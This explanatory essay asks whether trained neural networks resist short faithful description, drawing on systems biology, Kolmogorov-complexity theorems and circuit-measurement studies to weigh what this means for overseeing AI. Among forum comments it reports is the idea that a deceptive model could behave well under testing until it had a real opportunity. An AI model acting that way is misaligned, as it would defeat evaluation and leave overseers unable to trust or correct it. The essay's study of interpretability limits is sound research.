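# Understanding neural networks that do not reduce to simple mechanisms, using the methods of systems biology

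## What it means for a neural network to resist reduction

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose the network's general layout and write a training procedure, which sets the parameters automatically by trial and correction. The trained network can write prose or sort photographs, but training does not give the engineers an explanation of how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to provide one by finding the working parts inside a trained network and establishing what each of them does.

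Researchers in the field have mostly hoped that a network's parts would be few enough, and clean enough, for a person to follow. That hope fails if a network is irreducibly complex, meaning that no description short enough for people to grasp is also faithful to what the network computes. (The term is also used in arguments against evolution, which are unrelated.) Nobody has shown whether today's large language models are irreducibly complex. Biologists have spent decades studying cells and nervous systems that resist short description, and have still learned to predict and treat a fair amount of what goes on in them. Systems biology is the branch that took on this problem most directly, so it is a reasonable place to look for methods.

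### How a transformer computes

The large language models in wide use are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Many interpretability researchers describe its internals using the terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers that can have tens of thousands of entries in a large model. That vector is the start of the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The stream itself does no processing, so at any depth it is the original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into scores for the next token.

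The layers alternate between attention and MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"). An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and what a head does is move information from one token to another. Its output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that the head gives to position $j$ when it updates position $i$. The learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what the head copies and how it writes the copy down. In "Mary lost her keys", a head might carry information from "Mary" to "her". An MLP layer works on each token's vector separately. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, puts it through a simple nonlinear function and writes the result back. The values that all these parts take on a particular input are the network's activations.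 Parameters stay fixed once training is over; activations change with every prompt.

Researchers can read the computation of a very small transformer directly from its parameters. A transformer with no layers can only predict the next token from the current one, and the product of its two matrices approximates a table of which tokens tend to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). Elhage and colleagues also extracted tables from models with one attention layer and no MLPs, showing where an earlier token and the current one together raise the odds of a third. They had much less success with MLP layers, and large models were far deeper, such as GPT-3, which had 96 layers. They estimated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the residual stream has about a hundred neurons before it and a hundred after it for each of its dimensions, all communicating through that stream.

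### What interpretability researchers look for

Neural networks are hard to explain even when researchers can record all their internal activity. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this access to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, and points out that the recordings still do not provide an explanation. Elhage and colleagues compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the working assumptions behind this kind of reverse engineering: activations encode internal variables, or features; successive layers combine the features in structured circuits; and the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can, at some level, describe.

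A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something identifiable, such as a vertical edge in a picture or positive sentiment in a sentence. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also use "feature" to mean the edge or the sentiment itself. The distinction is useful because one can have good evidence that a model represents sentiment without knowing where in the activations it does so.

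A circuit is a subset of components and connections that, on some researcher's account, produces a particular behaviour. A component is any part that researchers treat as a unit, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron or a feature. The worked example in Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) is a circuit that Chris Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's group generated the image that most activated each neuron in the early layers, and used these images to sort the neurons into families. One family seemed to detect curves. The group traced its connections back towards the input and found that simple edge filters fed into detectors for lines and rough curves, which fed into the curve detectors. To rule out the possibility that the neurons responded only to a few particular curved objects, the researchers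 tested them on synthetic curves with different fills and colours, and the neurons still responded. Finally, one of the group set the weights of an imitation circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. A few English sentences can describe what the circuit's parameters do, although there are around 50,000 of them.

Kästner and Crook reasonably regard the hand-built copy as a severe test. But curves are among the simplest visual features, and the circuit occupies only the first five layers of its network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, judged that researchers had so far analyzed only toy models or small parts of larger ones, and warned of cherry-picked successes.

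Progress elsewhere may be slow partly because networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them, a hypothesis called superposition. A single neuron might then respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers try to undo the overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry is one feature, such as one that is active only when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. But the entries depend on the experimenter's settings, which can produce anything from a few broad features to many narrow ones, and researchers have no agreed way to choose between them.

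Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means switching it off or replacing its output and seeing what changes. For example, they might switch off an attention head and check whether the model still connects "her" with "Mary". Ablation is the counterpart of gene knockout in biology and shares some of its pitfalls, since other components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

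### Short and faithful

The definition of irreducible complexity has to include the word "short", because otherwise no network would meet it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an η-faithful interpretation of a circuit as a causal model that abstracts the circuit and whose output differs from the circuit's by at most η across the inputs of some task. By that standard, every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, and a printout of all the parameters of a language model is faithful in the same useless way. The definition also has to include the word "faithful". Without it, no language model would meet the definition, because "it predicts the next token" is a short description of every language model.

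Faithfulness is easier to measure than length, though any measurement has to specify the inputs and interventions it covers. A description may match a network's outputs on ordinary text and still get the causes wrong, so researchers also check whether it predicts what happens when they alter the network's internals. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides the length of an explanation into the length needed to describe how the model's parts fit together, which depends only on the model, and the length needed to interpret those parts, which depends on who is interpreting them. For example, an explanation in terms of sine waves is shorter for an engineer than for most other people. Whether a network counts as irreducible therefore always depends on the error tolerance, the range of inputs and the intended reader.

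Present tools do not measure the length of the shortest description of a network's computation. Sparse autoencoders search for short descriptions of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) discusses VPD, a method that searches for short descriptions of the parameters that matter on each input, and acknowledges that this too is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. The computation may therefore have a short description even if either tool returns an unmanageably long list.

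### Incompressible, uncompressed, or beyond us

When people say that nobody can understand a given network, they may mean that it can't be put in a much shorter form. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make this case with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has more than $10^{10^{48}}$ possible games, and nobody knows a compact way to say how good a position is. People have long tried to distil Go into books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that this is because, after any small number of rules, the rules left out still carry a lot of information. They think that broadly capable systems should be even harder to compress, because so much of the knowledge in such a system is arbitrary. For example, no principle generates the facts that balloons are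 rubber or foil, that clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones.

This argument is persuasive about knowledge but less so about mechanism. A telephone directory is nearly incompressible, yet it is easy to understand because the procedure for using it fits in a sentence. If a network's stored facts could be cleanly separated from the procedures that use them, people could understand the network well even though its full description would be very long. The worrying case is a network whose procedures are also incompressible or cannot be separated from its facts. Theorems about compression bear on how likely that case is.

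A much weaker claim is that nobody has compressed these networks yet. Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that no one familiar with the methods of the day would claim a good understanding of AlexNet, AlphaGo or GPT-2. This describes the limits of those methods, and they allowed that someone might yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks that would let programmers write a Go-playing network directly, without training. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) presents a more hopeful view, that because only certain sets of weights let a network perform well on real images, those sets may share essential properties. Identifying these properties would shorten the description.

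A network may also have a compressed form that people cannot follow. Researchers have compressed networks that classify photographs to about 100,000 free parameters, and Lillicrap and Kording deny that the result is understandable to humans in any meaningful sense, though they add that a superhuman intelligence might understand it. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott compare file sizes. They argue that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes while an explanation people can grasp takes up perhaps a kilobyte, and that if a kilobyte were enough, nobody would have needed the terabytes. But a kilobyte, about a paragraph, is a very strict limit. We usually consider airliners understandable even though no single engineer keeps a whole design in mind, because people divide the knowledge among themselves and look up what they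 need. Whether they could do the same for a network depends on whether it divides into parts that one person can study without knowing all the others.

### What biologists did with the parts list

Molecular biology owes much of its success to dividing things up in this way. Researchers split a process into operations, assign each to a part of the cell, and put the parts back together in an explanation. Green, Şerban and colleagues note in *Network Analyses in Systems Biology* that this works well when the behaviour of each part depends mainly on its own internal organisation. In highly integrated systems with a lot of feedback, a part behaves differently once it is removed. By the early 2000s biologists had long catalogues of genes, proteins and metabolites, including the sequence of the human genome with its roughly 20,000 genes. They could not tell from these catalogues what a cell would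 do when something in it changed, because that depended on how the parts acted on one another.

Systems biology developed around this problem. According to Green and colleagues, the field is distinguished by its research strategies rather than by a particular subject matter. Its practitioners search for network motifs, small wiring patterns that occur far more often than in a suitably randomised version of the same network. They run perturbation screens, disturbing many parts singly or together and measuring the same set of effects each time. They analyse robustness to find out which properties of a system persist under which changes. They also build partial models, which cover only some behaviours or conditions, and state where those models stop being valid.

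Interpretability researchers now commonly compare networks to organisms. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* bases the comparison on how they arise, noting that evolution follows simple principles but produces very intricate mechanisms. Kästner and Crook go further, arguing that researchers should investigate any sufficiently complex AI system as they would an organism, coordinating many techniques and revising their hypotheses as they go, instead of applying one explanation tool at a time to one decision at a time. They answer the objection that biologists do not fully understand brains either by pointing out that networks are much easier to study, since researchers know the architecture, the training data and every connection weight, and can run any experiment they like. But this access does not make a network less integrated, and the strategies that Kästner and Crook want to borrow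 include decomposition and localisation, which Green and colleagues describe as failing in tightly integrated systems. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers face the same bottlenecks when they try to infer mechanisms from observations.

### What understanding is for

Someone without a complete explanation of a system may still be able to predict, intervene, bound or diagnose, but may have some of these abilities without the others. A very coarse description can be enough to predict what a system will do on new inputs, as when a physicist predicts the behaviour of a gas from its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains allow much of this, since gas atoms are interchangeable and have short memories, while each brain cell may be unique. They do think a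 lossy model of something like eye movement could be useful. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum essay sceptical of the whole field, also gives coarse-grained models a realistic chance of predicting robustly in unfamiliar conditions, within a limited scope.

Intervening means changing behaviour in a chosen way without spoiling the rest. A successful edit does not establish that anyone has found the mechanism, because researchers have had strong evidence that a model stores a fact in one place and then changed the fact by editing another. A bound is a limit on what a system will do under stated conditions; engineers give a bridge a load limit without forecasting every vibration. Diagnosis works backwards from a failure to its cause. For example, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A tool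 that highlights the label as the influential part of the image does not explain why the label outweighs the apple. Investigators who looked inside the model found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the error and let them predict similar ones.

Overseeing an AI system means deciding what to trust it with, watching it and correcting it, which draws on all four. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which Kästner and Crook quote, requires the overseers of a high-risk system to understand its "relevant capacities and limitations", to detect anomalies and to be able to step in. None of this obviously requires a complete explanation. Kästner and Crook agree that fairly abstract descriptions will sometimes be enough, but they think testing alone is not enough because nobody can test every input. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that abstract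 descriptions leave out rare cases, which are often where the harm occurs. A bound would have to cover those cases to be of much use.

Researchers disagree about whether overseers need to plan for irreducible networks. The AI Frontiers commentary calls the returns from a decade of interpretability work "roughly nonexistent" and advises planners to assume that the mechanistic approach will fail. Kästner and Crook had already responded to the argument that networks are too large to understand mechanistically. They argue that nobody has to inspect each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, because patterns recur, as curve detectors do at different orientations, and each recurrence shortens the description. In their view, the degree to which a given network can be decomposed is a question for experiment, and experimenters do not yet agree even on whether single neurons can be interpreted. Some findings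 fit either view. Dictionaries that change with the experimenter's settings look like a failure to anyone who hopes to carve networks "at their joints", as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) put it in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition, any more than an organism does, and would judge each decomposition by the predictions and interventions it supports.

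## Mathematical and philosophical arguments about short explanations

A trained network may have no short faithful description, and Kolmogorov complexity gives a precise way to state this possibility. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops. A string that repeats "01" a million times has very low complexity because one line of code prints it. Switching to another programming language changes $K(x)$ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages.

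Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard proof, which only requires counting. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. There are at most $2^{n-k}$ programs of $n-k$ bits or fewer, provided that each program marks its own end. Since a program prints only one string, the share of strings with a program at least $k$ bits shorter than themselves is at most

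$$\frac{2^{n-k}}{2^n} = 2^{-k}$$

For $k = 10$ that is about one string in a thousand, and for $k = 20$ about one in a million. The counting argument shows only that incompressible objects are common. A file of randomly chosen parameters would almost certainly be incompressible, but training does not choose parameters at random, so trained networks may be compressible.

### Two theorems about faithful explanations

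*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies Kolmogorov complexity to explanations. It treats an AI system as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that imitates it. The complexity $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $f$ on every input. According to Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem, if $K(g) < K(f) - c$, where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the choice of computer, then $f$ and $g$ disagree on at least one input. If they agreed everywhere, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption.

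This theorem is close to a restatement of the definition. It guarantees only one disagreement, possibly on an input nobody would ever type. It concerns the shortest program that computes the network's function, which may be far smaller than the network's file. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned without any human games. Its networks are large, but the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are simple to describe. A program containing the rules, the algorithm and the seed for its random numbers would reproduce such a network exactly. The theorem therefore allows a short, perfectly faithful explanation that consists of instructions for training AlphaZero again, from which nobody would learn how it plays. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run, which matters to people who want an explanation.

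Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also consider how well the system performs. They prove a "quadrilemma": no system can have all four of a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation, and complete faithfulness of that explanation. They measure performance by the probability $Q(y \mid x)$ that the system gives to the right answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The complexity of the environment is $C(y \mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer when given the prompt. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any precision. Suzuki and Wang do not define interpretability but assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, so ruling out short explanations also rules out interpretable ones. By their estimate, a person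 reading nonstop gets through about 4 billion bits a year, while a model with only a billion parameters takes up 16 billion bits.

Leaving out some small terms, and writing $e_x$ for a faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on prompt $x$, their inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{Q(y \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{length of } e_x \text{ in bits}\right] \gtrsim \mathbb{E}\left[C(y \mid x)\right]$$

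where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and right answers. The proof turns the explanation into part of a compressed file. Anyone who has $e_x$ can compute the system's probabilities, and a standard coding method then gives likely answers short codes and unlikely answers long ones. The right answer gets a code of about $\log_2 (1/Q)$ bits. Together, the decoder, the explanation and the code form a program that prints the right answer, and by definition no such program is shorter than $C(y \mid x)$. If the right answers are complex and the system gives them high probability, the explanation has to supply the missing bits.

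This requirement is weak for a single prompt. Suppose the right answer is 10,000 bits long, no shorter program can derive it from the prompt, and the model gives it a probability of $2^{-2000}$. The explanation then needs at least about 8,000 bits, or some 1,100 characters, which is shorter than the answer. $C(y \mid x)$ can never be much greater than the answer's length, because a program can always contain the answer and print it.

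The required length grows when one explanation has to cover many prompts. Suppose a model assigns high probability to its answers to a million unrelated questions, and each answer contains 20 bits that nobody could work out from the question. If we treat the whole list as one long prompt, the inequality requires an explanation of about 20 million bits, which would take nearly two days of nonstop reading. These bits are stored facts. Where many different replies would be acceptable, even an excellent model gives each of them a low probability, so the first term of the inequality is large and the explanation can be short. It has to be long only where the model assigns high probability to answers that nobody could derive. In this respect, the theorem is a more exact version of Lillicrap and Kording's point about clowns and balloons. Neither settles whether the procedures that use the facts are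 short.

Suzuki and Wang also assume without proof that real systems work in complex environments. Nobody can compute $C(y \mid x)$ for ordinary language, and if a short program could produce the right answers, there would be no quadrilemma. They point out that programs wrote poor text until large language models arrived, which is decent evidence that no such short program exists.

### A rule and its exceptions

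Suppose that a network sorts a million possible inputs, numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, into "allow" and "refuse". A full table of its decisions takes a million bits. Someone then finds a rule that matches the network on 99% of the inputs and fits into a sentence of about 1,000 bits. The rule is wrong about 10,000 inputs, and a completely faithful account has to say which ones. The number of bits needed to pick out one set of 10,000 inputs from all the possible sets is

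$$\log_2 \binom{1{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} \approx 81{,}000$$

or about eight bits for each exception. By the counting argument, hardly any of these sets has a much shorter description. The first 99% of the network's behaviour therefore costs about 1,000 bits to describe, and the last 1% costs about 80 times as much.

This holds only if the exceptions have no pattern. If the 10,000 exceptions were exactly the multiples of 100 among the inputs, a few more words would complete the explanation. We cannot tell from the arithmetic which case is closer to a real network.

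Rao distinguishes an explanation's average error from its worst-case error. The rule in this example has an average error of 1%, but on its worst inputs it is completely wrong. Suppose that five of the 10,000 exceptions are dangerous requests that the network allows, although the rule predicts it will refuse them. A tester who tried 10,000 random inputs would have about a 5% chance of finding any of them. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in their AI Frontiers commentary, quote the psychologist Bob Rehder's warning that people seeking explanations tend to look for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

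Yet the five requests, though hard to find in this example, take only about 93 bits to list once someone has found them. An overseer could leave most of the 81,000 bits unwritten if there were some way to search the exceptions for the harmful ones. Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how difficult that search is.

### Arguments from complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott reach a pessimistic conclusion about short explanations without using theorems. They describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections and produce properties that a smaller collection of the same parts would lack. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space instead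 of the next, because too many small influences were involved. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved "ages ago".

Hinton's remark is good evidence that a handful of simple rules won't be enough, but weaker evidence against a textbook-length explanation. Earlier programmers may have failed to write one because they did not know what to put in it. Meteorologists forecast fairly well from temperature, pressure and wind, so the comparison with weather is also less discouraging than it seems. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept this. They object to explanations that start from the smallest parts, and would rather begin with patterns of activity across many neurons.

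*The limited upside of interpretability* relies on computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for processes without shortcuts. Predicting the state of such a process after a million steps requires running all million steps or doing an equally long computation. Planetary motion has shortcuts, so astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far into the future. The essay argues that an AI agent in a complicated environment is more like an ecosystem, and that the most efficient way to predict what it will do is to run it in that exact environment. As a warning, it cites the Human Brain Project, a \$1.6 billion effort to simulate the brain from its neurons up, which the essay says failed because brains are irreducible.

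Irreducibility concerns time and Kolmogorov complexity concerns length, so a system can be difficult in one respect and easy in the other. Many of Wolfram's examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight bits specify the rule. Wolfram nevertheless conjectured, from numerical experiments, that there is no shortcut to predicting most of the automata with complicated behaviour. A telephone directory, by contrast, is very long but quick to use. People can usually run language models quickly and cheaply, so the lack of a shortcut is mainly a problem when overseers can't safely run the model or don't know what environment it will be used in.

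Several commenters on the essay thought that its argument proved too much. Humans are presumably irreducible in the same sense, yet we constantly predict one another from goals, habits and knowledge. Nobody can tell which moves AlphaZero will make without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. One commenter objected that predictability comes in degrees, with chemistry near one end and ecology near the other, and that the label "irreducible" hides this. Another doubted that running a model could replace looking inside it for detecting deception, because a deceptive model might behave well until it had a real opportunity.

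The essay agreed that coarse facts of this kind would be valuable, but predicted that researchers would extract them from a network's internals too slowly for them to help much. Irreducibility alone does not support this forecast about the pace of research. The failure of the Human Brain Project does not settle the matter either, because, as one commenter suggested, poor management and inflated goals could explain it just as well.

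### Reasons to expect some structure

Trained networks are very unlikely to be typical of the strings in the counting argument. A good network does well on inputs that were not in its training data, which it could not do unless its parameters captured regularities that the old and new inputs share. But a short description only helps people who can find it. Finzi and colleagues discuss pseudorandom generators, which are short programs that stretch a secret key into a much longer string. Anyone with the key can describe the string briefly, but if such generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no feasible test allows anyone else to distinguish the string from noise. Parts of a trained network could also have short descriptions that are infeasible to find.

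The shortest description may also be the wrong one to look for. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose very simple rules produce recognisable objects, such as gliders, that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules, but one with less power does better to learn the types of object and how they behave, even though describing these takes more words than stating the rules.

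Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, argued in 1962 that we should expect complex systems to have parts that people can study separately. He called a system nearly decomposable if its components interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups. One can write the strengths of the interactions as a matrix

$$A = D + \varepsilon C$$

where $D$ holds the interactions within groups, $C$ holds those between groups, and $\varepsilon$ is small. Over short periods, each group behaves almost as if the others were absent. Over long periods, it responds to the overall state of the other groups but hardly at all to their details. Investigators can then study the groups one at a time, and afterwards study how summaries of the groups affect one another.

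Simon used a parable about two watchmakers to explain why such systems should be common. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls to pieces whenever the telephone rings. One assembles each watch in one go, while the other first makes stable units of ten parts. If there is a 1% chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part, the first finishes about one attempt in 23,000, and the second completes about 90% of the units. Simon thought evolution would favour systems made of stable units for the same reason.

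The parable fits neural networks less well. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts all the parameters together by small amounts. Interrupting training destroys nothing, and connections between distant parts carry no obvious penalty. In a transformer, every layer can read what all the earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Simon's argument is a reason to look for weakly connected groups, but only measurements can show whether a particular network has them. Simon also saw that the evidence for such groups might be biased, because we might largely fail to understand complex systems without them. One commenter on the forum essay suggested that designers might build in separate modules for modelling the world, planning and judging outcomes. The essay's author doubted that a system with enough hand design to be predictable would also be highly capable.

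### Predictable summaries of unpredictable systems

Systems without shortcuts can still have predictable features. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to simplify all 256 of the elementary cellular automata that Wolfram had studied. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for a way to replace each block with a single symbol, so that the symbols followed a rule of their own. This is a form of coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed variables with a few summary variables. For blocks of three cells the condition is

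$$P(f^{3}(a)) = g(P(a))$$

where $a$ is the row of cells, $f$ is the original rule, $P$ is the summary and $g$ is the new rule. Running the original for three steps and then summarising it has to give exactly the same result as summarising it first and running the new rule for one step.

They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If one counts a block of three cells as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from both ends, so it is easy to predict when a region will disappear. Changing a detail that this summary leaves out can alter the original pattern without limit but does not change the summary.

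Rule 146 is not among the automata that mathematicians have proved irreducible, and the result is weaker for those that are. Rule 110 is one of them, because it can carry out any computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to a rule under which everything vanishes after one step, but only by tracking a pattern that rule 110 never produces. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, has a better example. They simplified a 14-state automaton, also capable of any computation, to a four-state one in which every cell stays as it is. The four-state version records only three kinds of lasting structure. However, the original automaton's inventors had left part of its rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with entries that leave a cell unchanged.

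These results show that irreducible systems can be predictable at some levels of description. They offer less reassurance about neural networks. Every cell of an automaton follows the same rule, whereas a network's weights differ from one connection to the next, and Israeli and Goldenfeld limit their claim to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. They also accepted any summary that worked, and found that the system determines which summaries are valid and observers can only choose among those. Overseers start with a specific question, such as whether a model will deceive its users, and there may be no valid summary that answers it.

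### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems allow no error on any input. The definition of an irreducibly complex network allows some error, so the hypothesis that today's models are irreducible is a stronger claim than either theorem. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they have no result about explanations that are only nearly faithful. They advise regulators to assume that explanations of AI systems will always be incomplete. This is sound advice for capable systems in complex environments, but it is no reason to expect poor explanations.

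Researchers also cannot use these theorems to show that a particular network is irreducible. No procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a failed search for a short description does not prove that there is none. Repeated failures by good methods would only make the hypothesis that the network is irreducible more credible. Until someone finds a short description of a network, overseers may have to treat it as irreducible.

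## Measurements of how far current networks break into parts

Researchers have tested how well particular networks divide into parts of several sizes, from whole MLP blocks down to single neurons. The results have depended heavily on the size of the parts.

### Parts that recur and parts that are specific

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, tested whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same components matter from one example of a task to the next, and specific if it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. They studied five open models with roughly two to four billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two people in a sentence received something, copying a colour from the prompt in a multiple-choice question, and two sets of school science questions. Each task had 1,000 examples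 for finding circuits and 200 for testing them.

To find a circuit, Li and Subramani paired each prompt with a slightly altered one that has a different answer. One can measure a component's effect by copying its activation from the altered run into the original run and seeing how far the answer moves. Repeating this for every component is slow, so they used two fast approximations, EAP-IG and RelP, which score all the components at once. The circuit for each example was the top-scoring 10% of components, and the circuit for the task was every component that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as components, and again with individual MLP neurons.

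Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$, $S$ is the circuit for the task and $n$ is the number of examples, then

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Necessity measures how much the task depends on $S$. Ablating any large part of a network does some damage, so the measure compares $S$ with a random set of other components that has the same number of each type. Writing $\text{acc}$ for the accuracy that remains after an ablation,

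$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set}) - \text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing ablated})}$$

The specificity gap for a task is the accuracy the model loses on that task when researchers ablate the task's own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablate each of the other five tasks' circuits. If the gap is near zero, ablating another task's circuit does about as much harm, on average, as ablating the task's own.

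The circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent. Median reuse was 88.6% under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP, and necessity was clearly positive on every task except Boolean logic. But the specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under RelP. In one of the Llama models, Li and Subramani found 17 components in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, half of the model's 28. Ablating that many blocks probably ruins the model's performance on any task, so the small gap does not rule out specialised mechanisms inside the blocks. Addition did seem to have some components of its own. Ablating those it did not share with the task under comparison removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

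The results were reversed for single neurons. The specificity gap rose to 29.4 points under EAP-IG and 26.8 under RelP, but median reuse fell to 3.9% and 4.5%. In a model with 230,000 neurons, an example's circuit contains 23,000 of them, and at 3.9% reuse only about 900 would belong to the task's circuit. Though they contained so few neurons, the neuron circuits had higher necessity than the circuits of heads and blocks, except on the task about two people, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

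Low reuse can occur in an orderly network if its neurons specialise by topic. A neuron that responds only to text about volcanoes should matter for a science question about volcanoes and not for one about digestion. The higher neuron reuse in the colour and Boolean tasks fits this explanation, since their prompts presumably cover a narrower range of content. Low reuse still means that a faithful account of how a model answers science questions has to cover a great many neurons and specify when each one matters.

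Some of the apparent disorder may also come from the methods used to find circuits. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 for heads and blocks, and 0.16 for neurons. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.23 share about 37% of their components. Two random tenths of a network would have an overlap of about 0.05, so the two methods' results are more similar than chance would predict. But the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Since both methods try to estimate which components matter for the answer, at least one of them must often be wrong.

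### What attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers at Anthropic have avoided the problem of reuse by explaining one prompt at a time. Their method uses a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but is trained to reproduce the output of a model's MLP layers from a large dictionary of features. They run a prompt through the model, replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, and hold fixed where each attention head looks. They can then use simple multiplication to calculate the effect of one feature on a later one, and so how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the final answer. They delete the weak links to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

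The dictionaries are large. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes one for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, that has 589,824 features, or sixteen for every MLP neuron. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 collection of case studies, reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

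*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for this modest record. Attribution graphs do not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. The connections between features are also very noisy when averaged over many texts, and researchers get clean circuits only for single prompts. An attribution graph therefore explains one answer, and an overseer has to guess how far that explanation applies to the model's future behavior.

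Sparse autoencoders have a more basic shortfall, which is that a model predicts text less well when researchers replace its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits requires autoencoders at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse. Bushnaq thought many people had missed the problem because papers reported it as a small rise in loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. A small rise can undo a lot of learning, because a model that is already good needs a great deal of extra training to reduce its loss slightly. Two other interpretability researchers, Leo Gao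 and Neel Nanda, broadly agreed, though Nanda said that converting loss into computing power is hard to do accurately.

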